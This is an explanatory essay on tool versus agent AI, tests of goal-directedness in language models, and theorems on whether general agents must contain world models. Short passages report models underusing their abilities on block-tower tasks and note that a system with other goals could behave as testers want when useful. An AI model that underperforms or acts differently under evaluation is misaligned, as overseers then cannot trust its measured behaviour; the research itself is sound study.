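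*Tools versus agents* describes Karnofsky's distinction between a *tool* and an *agent*. Both start with the same instruction, to calculate which action would maximise some quantity. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky believed that programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action. He also predicted that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", a prediction that *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* proposes to test.

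The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose out to agents, partly for economic reasons. If a person's approval takes half the time needed to make a decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. When players first teamed up with chess programs, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including clicking the wrong move.

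Gwern also argues that agents will *think* better. A system asked for the cheapest suitable hall will give a better answer if it can decide which venues to contact and when to stop looking. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to just answer, so it can match the tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps. Gwern acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

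The proof compares the best possible systems, so it doesn't show that any particular tool lacks general intelligence. Gwern also counts choices inside a computation, such as which parts of an input a network weights most heavily, as actions. By that standard, an ordinary image classifier can be partly an agent, and the distinction between tools and agents nearly disappears. The argument is stronger when limited to actions that gather new information from outside.

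Karnofsky and Gwern were each partly right. The first widely used general-purpose systems mostly answered questions, as Karnofsky expected, and developers then gave them tools and trained them to finish tasks, as Gwern expected.

The blogger Veedrac argued that a model's outputs can have the same effects as a dangerous agent's actions even if the model isn't pursuing any outcome. Veedrac's imagined model produces excellent answers in short steps, with no lasting internal search for ways to achieve a goal. If a person or program carries out a sufficiently powerful plan, its effects depend on the plan, regardless of whether a tool or an agent produced it. This weakens the idea that a predictor is harmless because it has no goals, and it is one reason why proposals to build non-agents for safety need to do more than keep goals out of the model.

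### Testing for a goal from outside

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. They don't first have to settle what goes on inside it. Yudkowsky's rule about coins and chess programs follows the same idea.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They imagine a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and can go either way. One hypothesis is that the mouse is trying to get the cheese, with some level of competence $\beta$. The alternative is that it moves at random. For a single choice among $n$ actions, their measure is how much better the first hypothesis predicts the behaviour:

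$$\text{score} = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the mouse's actual policy, and $\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a cheese-seeking mouse with competence $\beta$ would choose action $a$ in situation $s$. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always heads for it scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero.

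MacDermott and colleagues note that a system can score as highly on their measure by avoiding a goal as by pursuing it. In the speaker example, the imitator that emails 90% of the time scores 0.37 because its behaviour fits the hypothesis that it is trying to be refused. They suggest adding a minus sign to the scores of policies that do worse than chance. Even then, a system with a fixed habit of phoning would get the top score. One can tell a habit from a goal by changing the circumstances, for example by telling the system that the speaker never answers the phone. Training that rewards success in only one situation may produce only the habit.

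The result also depends on which outcomes the tester considers. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system with fixed responses looks perfectly goal-directed if its supposed goal is to produce exactly those responses. Scoring a language model on the text it writes would therefore reveal little about whether it pursues goals. A better test of the conference system would measure something its text can affect, such as whether the hall is booked.

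Everitt and colleagues wanted to separate willingness from ability, since a system may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. They defined goal-directedness as

$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{capable}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

where each $R$ is an average result. $R_{\text{capable}}$ is an estimate of how well the system would do if it made full use of its abilities. If random choices would build a tower of 15 cm, full use of its abilities 18 cm, and the model builds one of 17 cm, it scores two thirds.

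The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements had a typical error of 10%. To estimate the model's ability, the researchers separately asked it to find the height of a single block, then simulated how well it would choose blocks if it always measured that carefully. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with random errors in its actions and irrelevant Wikipedia passages as distractions. Each model did each task 30 times.

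Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, but they still fell well short of what it could do. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers took them through the same subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, so longer prompts did not explain most of the gap.

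These results are little guide to how today's models would score, but they show that a model can have the ability to achieve a goal without fully pursuing it. Why this happened is less clear. Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt, and a model whose post-training rewarded short answers might have stopped taking measurements early for that reason.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a goal square, and varied the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Rotating or reflecting the ordinary grids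 made no significant difference.

The model was clearly pursuing the goal in most runs, but its response to the key seems to have been closer to a habit. This may be because it was trained on text in which keys usually matter, although the experiment didn't test that explanation. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify a goal, partly because a system with different goals could behave as its testers want when that is useful to it, so they also examined the network's internal activity.

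Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either approach can measure goal-directedness objectively. When a mouse runs to some cheese, its goal could be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Each goal fits what the mouse did, and every further detail creates another candidate. Adding a second mouse makes the goal even harder to identify, because each animal's best move may then depend on what it thinks the other will do. They conclude that a score only indicates how well a particular formal model fits the system.

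No test can single out a system's goal from an unlimited list of possibilities, but a tester can still compare two specific hypotheses. Suppose a system organising a conference finds a new hall after the first one floods, and changes the invitations to match. The hypothesis that it is trying to make the conference happen predicts more of this behaviour than the hypothesis that it is copying an organiser's usual emails. The answer depends on which hypotheses the tester chose, but it is still useful to anyone deciding whether to give the system a budget.

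### Model or whole system

The tests above treat goal pursuit as one property, but an agent can also differ from a predictor in what it can affect. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents along four dimensions, each on a scale from 0 to 5. *Autonomy* is how far the system acts without outside direction. *Efficacy* is how much it can affect its environment, with physical environments weighted more than simulated ones. *Goal complexity* ranges from pursuing a single direct aim to balancing many subgoals and, at the top, generating new ones. *Generality* is the range of tasks it can handle.

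| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A system that only produces text scores above zero for efficacy, because people act on what they read. The two language models have the same generality, but Claude with tools is one level higher on everything else. Since they are different models, the table doesn't show how much of the difference came from the tools. The levels are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's judgements, not measurements.

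They do argue that the same model can have a very different profile depending on its tools and surroundings. This supports classifying the whole system: the model, its prompt, its scaffold and whatever it is allowed to use. Barak similarly treats strength as a property of the person and forklift together. OpenAI and Anthropic also define agents as systems. *Defining AI Agents* quotes OpenAI's description of agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires the language model to direct its own process and tool use.

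One difficulty is deciding where the system ends. If it includes the person using it, an organiser with a search engine may count as an artificial general intelligence, which is absurd. Excluding anyone who chooses or approves the steps avoids that result, but then a single approval button can change how the system is classified. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel raise the related problem of when an agent has changed so much that it has become a different one. Developers can change a scaffold every week, and nobody can test every version.

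Everitt and colleagues, by contrast, take their results as evidence that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in most cases also when the researchers counted how often a model measured a block or how far it rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. However, every task involved blocks. The researchers also didn't vary the scaffold, so the experiment couldn't show how much the software around a model matters.

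A better test would be to run several models in each of several scaffolds, give every combination the same goals, and interrupt the work in the same ways. If a model kept pursuing its goals in every scaffold, even a loop of a few lines, researchers could reasonably attribute the persistence to the model. If it persisted only when a program stored the goal and repeated it to the model, they could attribute the persistence to the combination. Either way, only the whole system can book the hall, so a definition of AGI that requires action has to apply to the whole system. But a developer who releases a model for others to build on also needs to know what it will do in scaffolds that nobody has written yet.

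## Whether pursuing goals requires a model of the world

An agent pursues a goal by choosing actions for their expected effects, so it seems to need some information about what its actions do. For example, a conference organiser who has no idea how often venues answer emails would struggle to decide when to start phoning them. But in the 1980s researchers built robots that got around busy offices without an internal map, and some of those researchers concluded that intelligence doesn't need a model of the world.

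### The world as its own model

Rodney Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, described the problems with earlier mobile robots such as Shakey, which the research institute SRI built in the late 1960s. Shakey used its sensors to build a model of its surroundings, and a planner then worked out a route through the model without checking the real room. Such robots were extremely slow, even with the most powerful computers available and in rooms that researchers had simplified. They spent most of their computing time on perception and building the model. The model also went out of date, as when Stanford's Cart lost track of its position because shadows moved with the sun.

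Brooks connected his robots' sensors to their motors through a network of simple modules, each producing one behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles. The robots had no central map and used their sensors again whenever they needed an object's location. Brooks summed up this principle as "The world is its own best model." He reports that his first robot did better than the Cart on comparable tasks with much less computation. He also cites Pengi, a game-playing program that kept no record of individual bees. It tracked only the bee chasing it at the moment, since it had to run away whichever bee it was.

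Brooks allowed his robots to store some facts about what had happened, but he called a *complete* model of the environment both impossible to obtain and unnecessary. A historical review named after one of his earlier papers, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his complaint that critics often took that paper to advocate no representation at all. He did reject the compromise of adding a conventional planner on top of a reactive robot. He thought his approach could eventually account for human intelligence too, but said that whether he was right was an empirical question.

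An agent can learn facts about the present by looking again. A robot that sees a wall can turn, whatever it believed a minute ago. But no sensor can show what would happen after an action the robot hasn't taken. An organiser deciding whether to cancel a booking can look up today's prices, but also needs some idea of whether the hall will return the deposit. Brooks's principle is therefore most plausible when the right action depends mainly on what is in front of the agent, and least plausible for long tasks.

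### An earlier theorem

Two decades before Brooks's paper, the cyberneticists Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove that control requires a model. A regulator keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, they concluded that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system, meaning that the two share a structure. This became known as the *good regulator theorem*.

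The proof supports much less than the paper's title. According to a later critique by researchers at Google DeepMind, it shows that under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes outcomes as predictable as possible will always respond to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby call this fixed rule a model, but the rule could be to do the same thing in every state. For example, if a chemical plant runs most steadily with a certain valve closed, a valve welded shut would count as a model of the plant. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* also identifies misleading claims in the paper and reports a debate over whether the paper proves the claim in its title.

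### A theorem about general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment, however it was built or trained. Whether this answers Brooks depends on how the paper defines its terms.

Their *environment* has a finite number of states and at least two actions. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the environment moves to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. These probabilities never change, the agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.

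The simplest *goals* are to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, now, at the next step or eventually. *Composite goals* combine these into ordered sequences and can allow alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out six repair steps in order or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence, which is six in this example.

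The *failure rate* $\delta$ compares the agent with the best possible agent in the same environment:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{agent}) \ge (1-\delta) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{best possible agent})$$

If the best possible robot would get the machine repaired or reported 80% of the time, a robot with $\delta = 0.1$ must do so at least 72% of the time. The agent has to meet this standard for every composite goal up to depth $n$.

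A *world model* is a set of estimates $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of the transition probabilities, with a known limit on their error. Someone with these estimates can simulate the results of any series of actions. A record of the current state alone, such as the positions of the pieces on a chessboard, does not qualify, although some researchers use "world model" in that weaker sense.

Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's policy determines such a model. If $P$ is the true probability of a transition, the estimate is off by at most

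$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

Suppose that an action has an even chance of leading to a certain state, so $P = 0.5$. If an agent has a failure rate of 0.1 on goals up to depth 51, the estimate of $P$ is off by at most about 0.105, so it might come out as 0.4 or 0.6. If the agent keeps the same failure rate up to depth 501, the maximum error falls to 0.033. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 at depth 501 is far less competent and may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but the maximum error is still 0.1.

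The bound is much weaker for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand tries, the bound at depth 501 with a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.002, which is twice the event's probability. An agent could therefore treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. For example, a system that organises conferences well might lack an accurate estimate of how often halls flood.

### Reading a probability from a choice

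The proof works by offering the agent a carefully designed choice. Suppose that a venue answers an enquiry the same day with probability 0.3, and that the agent can send as many enquiries as it likes under the same conditions. Give it the following composite goal:

- press button A, then send 50 enquiries and get at most $k$ same-day answers;
- or press button B, then send 50 enquiries and get more than $k$ same-day answers.

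The agent can't influence the answers, so it can only pick the more likely alternative, and the button it presses shows which one it picked. With $k = 5$, a good agent presses B, because more than five answers are almost certain. With $k = 25$, it presses A. If the tester raises $k$ one step at a time, the best possible agent first switches from B to A at $k = 15$, because the chance of at most 14 answers is 45% and the chance of at most 15 is 57%. Dividing 15 by 50 gives 0.3, the probability that the tester wanted to know.

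An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but its failure rate limits how far off it can be. For 50 tries and a true probability of 0.3, the possible results are:

| Failure rate | First switch to "at most $k$" | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 14 to 16 | 0.28 to 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 11 to 19 | 0.22 to 0.38 |

Even the agent in the last row can't switch at $k = 10$. It would then succeed about 8% of the time, less than a tenth as often as the other option, which would succeed 92% of the time. With more tries, the share of enquiries that get an answer varies less, so the agent has less room for error and competence at deeper goals requires a more accurate model. Each try adds two subgoals, sending the enquiry and getting the required result, and the initial button adds one, so 50 tries make a goal of depth 101.

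A tester could repeat the procedure for every state, action and result to reconstruct the whole environment without looking inside the agent. Richens and colleagues relate this to planning, which derives a policy from a model and a goal, and to inverse reinforcement learning, which derives the goal from a model and a policy. Their procedure derives the model from the policy and the goals.

The goals in the proof are ordinary members of a natural class, made up of things to do in order and alternatives to choose between, so an agent that is competent across the class must be able to achieve them. One could still object that these goals are really exam questions about probabilities, and that the theorem shows only that an agent that gets the answers right must know them. This objection has some force, because a system could be excellent at organising conferences and still press the wrong button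 if nothing in its work depends on telling 30% from 33%, and the theorem would not apply to it. But the proof needs competence at only a small set of these goals, and Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of tasks would also work.

The theorem is consistent with what Brooks observed in his robots, which each had a few built-in behaviours and could not take on arbitrary new goals. But it counts against extending his approach to general intelligence if that means avoiding predictive knowledge altogether. In the proof, the agent can look at the true state of the world before every action, as Brooks recommends, and it still needs the transition probabilities to press the right button. Researchers could still follow Brooks in leaving out an explicit map. Reinforcement learning is *model-free* when the designers don't give the agent a separate component for predicting the environment.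 If such training ever produces a general agent, its policy will still contain a learned model of the environment.

### Recovering a model from imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that did not meet the theorem's conditions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, and the researchers retrained the agent ten times on different data for each amount of experience.

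In a simpler kind of question, an agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. If an event has a probability of 0.3, three successes in a row are slightly less likely than ten failures in a row, but more likely than eleven. An ideal agent would therefore choose ten failures over three successes, and three successes over eleven failures. Those two choices show that the probability lies between about 0.29 and 0.30.

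Every agent failed some goals completely, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The method still worked, and with questions up to depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those with 10,000. The error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the greatest depth at which an agent's *average* failure rate stayed at 4%. The theorem's bound shrinks at the same rate, although it is based on an agent's worst-case failure rate.

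Deeper questions helped little beyond depth 50. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, but only to 0.031 at depth 600. The remaining error probably came from the agents' own imprecise learning. An agent had tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times on average, too few to learn the probabilities much more precisely.

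The experiment is weaker evidence about agents without explicit models, because the researchers built these agents to estimate the transition probabilities from experience and plan with the estimates. It shows that the procedure can recover a model that is known to be there, even from an agent with serious failures. It would be more informative to run the procedure on agents built without an explicit model and check whether the recovered probabilities became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals.

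### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound is useless for goals of depth 1, so Richens and colleagues asked whether agents with only immediate goals need a model. They call an agent *myopic* if it is only good at choosing the action most likely to lead to a desired state at the next step. They proved that no procedure can learn anything about any particular transition probability from a myopic agent's policy, even if the agent always chooses perfectly.

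The reason is that a myopic agent only has to rank its actions. Suppose it wants a speaker to say yes and chooses to phone instead of sending an email. It would make the same choice whether phoning worked 80% of the time and email 20%, or phoning worked 3% of the time and email 2%. Phoning would also be a correct choice if both methods worked equally well, whatever their success rate. The proof considers environments in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1. Goals with several steps avoid this problem because a tester can compare an event with repetitions of the same event, as in the choice between three successes and ten failures.

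A text predictor may have a detailed world model even though it produces one token at a time, just as a chess master who is asked only for the next move still has a detailed model of the game. The theorem shows only that a myopic agent doesn't need a model and that its choices can't reveal one.

A text predictor isn't myopic in this sense anyway. Its training penalises it for assigning the wrong probabilities, whereas a myopic agent loses nothing by getting them wrong as long as it ranks its actions correctly. If its training text contains thousands of records of phone calls to speakers, its penalty will depend on whether it predicts a success rate of 80% or 3%. The next token may also depend on something that happened many pages earlier, or on the result of a long chain of events that the text doesn't describe. Experiments on language models can test whether training on text actually produces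 a model of the world.

### Agents that act at random or can't see everything

The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state of its environment. Real agents often meet neither condition. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extended the result to agents that don't meet these conditions.

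If the agent can choose at random, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to decide between "at most $k$" and "more than $k$" succeeds half the time, whatever the true probability is. Even the best possible agent can't do better than certain success, so the coin-tosser's failure rate on these goals is never above one half, yet its choices give no information about the true probability. An agent with a failure rate below one half has to favour the likelier option when the gap between the two options' probabilities is large enough. The error bound is somewhat looser than for an agent that never chooses at random. For an even chance, depth 501 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.046, compared with 0.033.

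The extension to partly hidden environments is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof require almost no navigation. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach the right state and take the right action, and the goals set no deadline. Only the first decision requires skill, when the agent chooses which option to aim for. The agent may even achieve its goal without ever finding out.

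The result depends on defining goals by the real states of the world. If a goal concerns only what the agent observes, and every state looks the same to it, the agent doesn't need to know the probabilities. The result might also fail if agents had to reach their goals quickly. These conditions matter because real systems usually have deadlines, and people usually judge them by what they can observe. A company may check that the booking system shows a confirmed hall but not that the hall exists. A system good at producing confirmations in the database would need a model of the database, but not necessarily of the halls.

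In a separate result for agents that never choose at random, Cifuentes reduced the number of goals an agent has to master. The original proof uses goals with a huge number of alternatives, because 15 answers can arrive among 50 enquiries in many different orders. Goals with only two alternatives, such as a run of successes or a run of failures, are enough, and the error then shrinks faster as the depth increases. The theorem is therefore harder to dismiss as a result about nearly omnipotent agents.

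Both versions still assume that the agent can always get back to an earlier state, because the proof requires it to return repeatedly to the same situation and try the same action. A conference happens once, and an organiser who loses a deposit can't go back and undo the mistake. Agents may need predictions even more when mistakes are permanent, but neither proof shows this.

### Knowing only part of the world

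A different objection concerns the requirement that an agent be competent at *all* goals up to a given depth. In *World Models in Pieces*, a conference paper from June, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that no realistic agent keeps meeting this requirement as the depth increases. They proved that for any imperfect agent and any failure rate below 1, there is a goal deep enough that the agent exceeds that rate. The proof constructs this goal by repeating one at which the agent is imperfect. An agent that is 10% less likely than the best possible agent to succeed once is 52% less likely to succeed seven times in a row and 90% less likely to succeed 22 times in a row. The proof assumes that the agent responds the same way each time, so it doesn't cover an agent that learns from its earlier attempts.

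This doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which applies separately at each depth. An agent can have a low failure rate up to depth 100 and a very high one at depth 10,000. The button example shows why this should happen. Suppose an agent estimates that venues answer 32% of enquiries when they actually answer 30%. With 50 enquiries, its worst mistake is to press B at $k = 15$, which makes it 24% less likely to succeed than the best possible agent. With 5,000 enquiries, it switches buttons at about $k = 1{,}600$ instead of $1{,}500$. Just before switching, it bets on a result with about a one in a thousand chance.

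The objection does weaken one way of presenting the theorem, as the claim that any agent with a fixed failure rate must have an almost perfect model if its goals are deep enough. That claim is true, but only because an agent with a flawed model could not have kept its failure rate fixed.

Lu and colleagues propose testing an agent's knowledge one transition at a time instead. They use goals on which the best possible success rate depends only on that transition, and ask the agent to choose between getting a result exactly $r$ times in $n$ tries and exactly $r + 1$ times. If its choices are consistent with the true probability, they certify the transition. For failure rates below one half, the error in the recovered probability is then at most

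$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

For an even chance, 100 tries and a failure rate of 0.01, this bound is about 0.008, compared with 0.05 for the original bound. But its second term doesn't shrink with more tries. At a failure rate of 0.1 that term stays at about 0.03, so with enough tries the original bound is tighter. The local method is most useful when an agent is very reliable at a given step and nobody has evidence about very long goals.

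In a simulated maze of 625 cells, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper. As in the earlier experiment, the researchers built the agent to plan with an explicit model, so the results show what happens when such a model is good in some places and bad in others, but not whether other kinds of agent have one.

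To certify a transition with this test, the tester must already know its true probability or have a good estimate of it. This is reasonable in a simulator, or for a step that a company has logged thousands of times, but not in a situation that is new to everyone. Failure is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have the wrong probability, or it may have the right one and plan badly.

Still, it is more realistic to require an agent to model parts of the world than all of it. Lu and colleagues point out that success on a long task often depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website or submitting a form. An agent that organises conferences needs to predict what will happen when it pays a deposit, but it can be wrong about halls it will never contact. The theorists now partly agree with Brooks, who thought complete models were unnecessary and unobtainable, but unlike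 him, they require accurate predictions at the critical steps.

### Having a model and using it

Richens and colleagues say they proved only that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. In their proof, "contains" means that someone with the right procedure could extract the information from the policy. By that definition, the table of precomputed answers that Legg and Hutter were willing to call intelligent would contain a world model. If it listed the best action for every goal and every history, a tester could query it about buttons A and B and recover every probability. But the table would never predict anything or compare plans, because all the planning would have taken place when someone filled it in.

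No real system could store such a table for more than a tiny environment, which is a good reason to suspect that a general agent works out at least some of its actions from more compact knowledge. This argument is about memory and computing power and isn't part of the theorem. A trained network could also do both, using stored responses for familiar goals and something more like planning for the rest.

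A tester could look for signs of whether an agent consults a model of the world or relies on stored responses by changing a single fact, much as one distinguishes goal-directed behavior from habit. Suppose the agent learns halfway through its work that a venue has stopped answering emails. If it chooses actions by consulting a model, this one correction should affect every plan that involves writing to that venue, including plans for goals it has never had before. If it relies on stored responses, it may correct only the response it just used and keep emailing the venue whenever the goal is slightly different.

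Adapting to such changes may also take more knowledge than the theorem guarantees. Richens and colleagues combine their result with earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt to show that an agent can be perfect at every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. For example, a hall's website might go down whenever its phone line does. An agent that knows how often this happens can plan for it without knowing which failure causes the other. But if the hall replaces its phone system, only an agent that knows the cause can predict whether the website will stay up.

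## Whether training on text gives a model of the world

An agent that can predict the effects of its actions must have learned to do so from something. Language models learn mostly from text, and people seldom write down what everyone knows, such as what happens when someone leans too far back in a folding chair. Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, therefore thinks text will never be enough. He left Meta after 12 years to found AMI Labs, which is trying to build AI that understands the physical world. His opponents think a network can't become very good at predicting text about the world without learning a good deal about it.

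### A hundred terabytes

LeCun often supports his view with a calculation, which he repeated in an interview covered by the Chinese news site Sina in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is nearly all the text that is publicly available online. At about three bytes per token, that comes to roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and about 2 megabytes per second reach the brain through the optic nerve:

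$$16{,}000 \text{ h} \times 3{,}600 \text{ s/h} \times 2 \text{ MB/s} \approx 115 \text{ TB}$$

A small child has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from text. LeCun concludes that nobody will ever reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

The calculation doesn't support that conclusion by itself. The two totals are about equal, so if only bytes mattered, the model should know about as much as the child. Much of what a child sees is also repetitive, because a room hardly changes from one moment to the next. People who are blind from birth get almost none of this visual data and still develop general intelligence, though they can touch things and move around. LeCun also needs the premise that text leaves out something that more text can't replace.

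He defended that premise in Seoul in October, according to the Chinese site ifeng's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). Any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, he said, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He thinks language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, whereas most information about the real world is much harder to predict. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar argument from July, that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

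The driving example does little to show that text is the obstacle, because self-driving cars learn largely from cameras and other sensors. LeCun also has a newer argument. According to *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026), he and Randall Balestriero reported in late October that a small, "well-fed" model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. That would be good evidence that size can't make up for the wrong data, but it wouldn't show that text is always the wrong data.

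### What a sentence can teach

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the case for text. Ordinary writing is full of events, actions and consequences, and next-token prediction can teach different things depending on what comes before the missing words. Take three unfinished sentences:

- "Maya yanked the tablecloth, and the glasses" requires the result of an action.
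- "The glasses lay in pieces because Maya had" requires the action that led to a result.
- "Maya wanted the tablecloth but didn't want to break anything, so she" requires a suitable action.

A network that represents how tablecloths and glasses behave will predict all three better than one that doesn't. Training therefore favors such a representation but doesn't guarantee it, since some shortcut may predict the text almost as well.

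Both sides use "world model" for several abilities. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, report that LeCun's own definition has two parts. A world model should fill in missing information about the present and predict what would follow from imagined actions. Between these lies a third ability, which is to predict what will happen next as a spectator. For an AI system organising a conference, they are:

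- representing the present state, such as working out from a long email thread that the hall is booked but the caterer isn't;
- predicting the next state, such as expecting the caterer to reply by Friday;
- predicting the effect of its own action, such as what would happen if it cancelled the hall.

With $h_t$ for everything observed so far, $s_t$ for the state and $a_t$ for an action, the system needs to know

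$$s_t \text{ given } h_t, \qquad P(s_{t+1} \mid h_t), \qquad P(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, \text{do } a_t)$$

where "do" means that the system itself brings the action about. The difference matters because, as with the experienced organisers who phone their speakers, an action in a record can be a sign of something else. Organisers mostly send a second email when a venue has ignored the first, so a spectator who sees one is right to become more pessimistic. An agent that mistook this for the email's effect would never follow up with anyone.

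The theorem about general agents concerns the effects of actions, but many of the best-known experiments on language models tested only whether the models represent the present state.

### A board that nobody showed the network

In 2022 researchers trained a small network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each new disc flips any opposing discs it traps in a line. Every move was one of 60 tokens, such as "A4". *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that the network received only the moves, never the rules. The main version used random legal moves, so knowing good strategy didn't help.

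The researchers then trained a *probe*, a small separate model, to read the board from the network's internal activity. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that Othello-GPT represented the board and used this representation to predict moves. When the researchers edited the activity to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the test with seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needed no labelled boards.

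This is strong evidence that sequence prediction can produce a representation of something the network has never seen. However, Othello is an unusually favourable case because the list of moves completely determines the board, whereas an email thread about a conference seldom contains enough information to work out the state of the conference.

### Good directions from a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) doubted that the usual tests were strict enough. One common test is whether the model's next move is legal. They imagined a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which play continues until all seven columns are full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A model that is nearly always right may therefore be far from recovering the rules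 of its world, though they proved that a model that always identifies exactly which moves are legal has recovered them.

For a stricter test, they used the street map of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They generated turn-by-turn routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, and trained networks to predict the next turn. One network was trained on shortest routes and another on random walks. They then tested whether each network allowed the same onward turns after different routes to the same intersection, and whether it could tell different places apart. Finally, they forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's predicted turn with a random legal one.

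| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Treats the same place alike | 10% | 50% |
| Tells different places apart | 20% | 100% |
| Completes a valid route | 99% | 99% |
| The same, with a 10% chance of a detour at each turn | 8% | 100% |

The first network's routes were the shortest possible 97% of the time, but it could rarely find the way after a wrong turn. The second handled detours well, but the map the researchers drew from its routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Random errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the resulting drawing was much more accurate.

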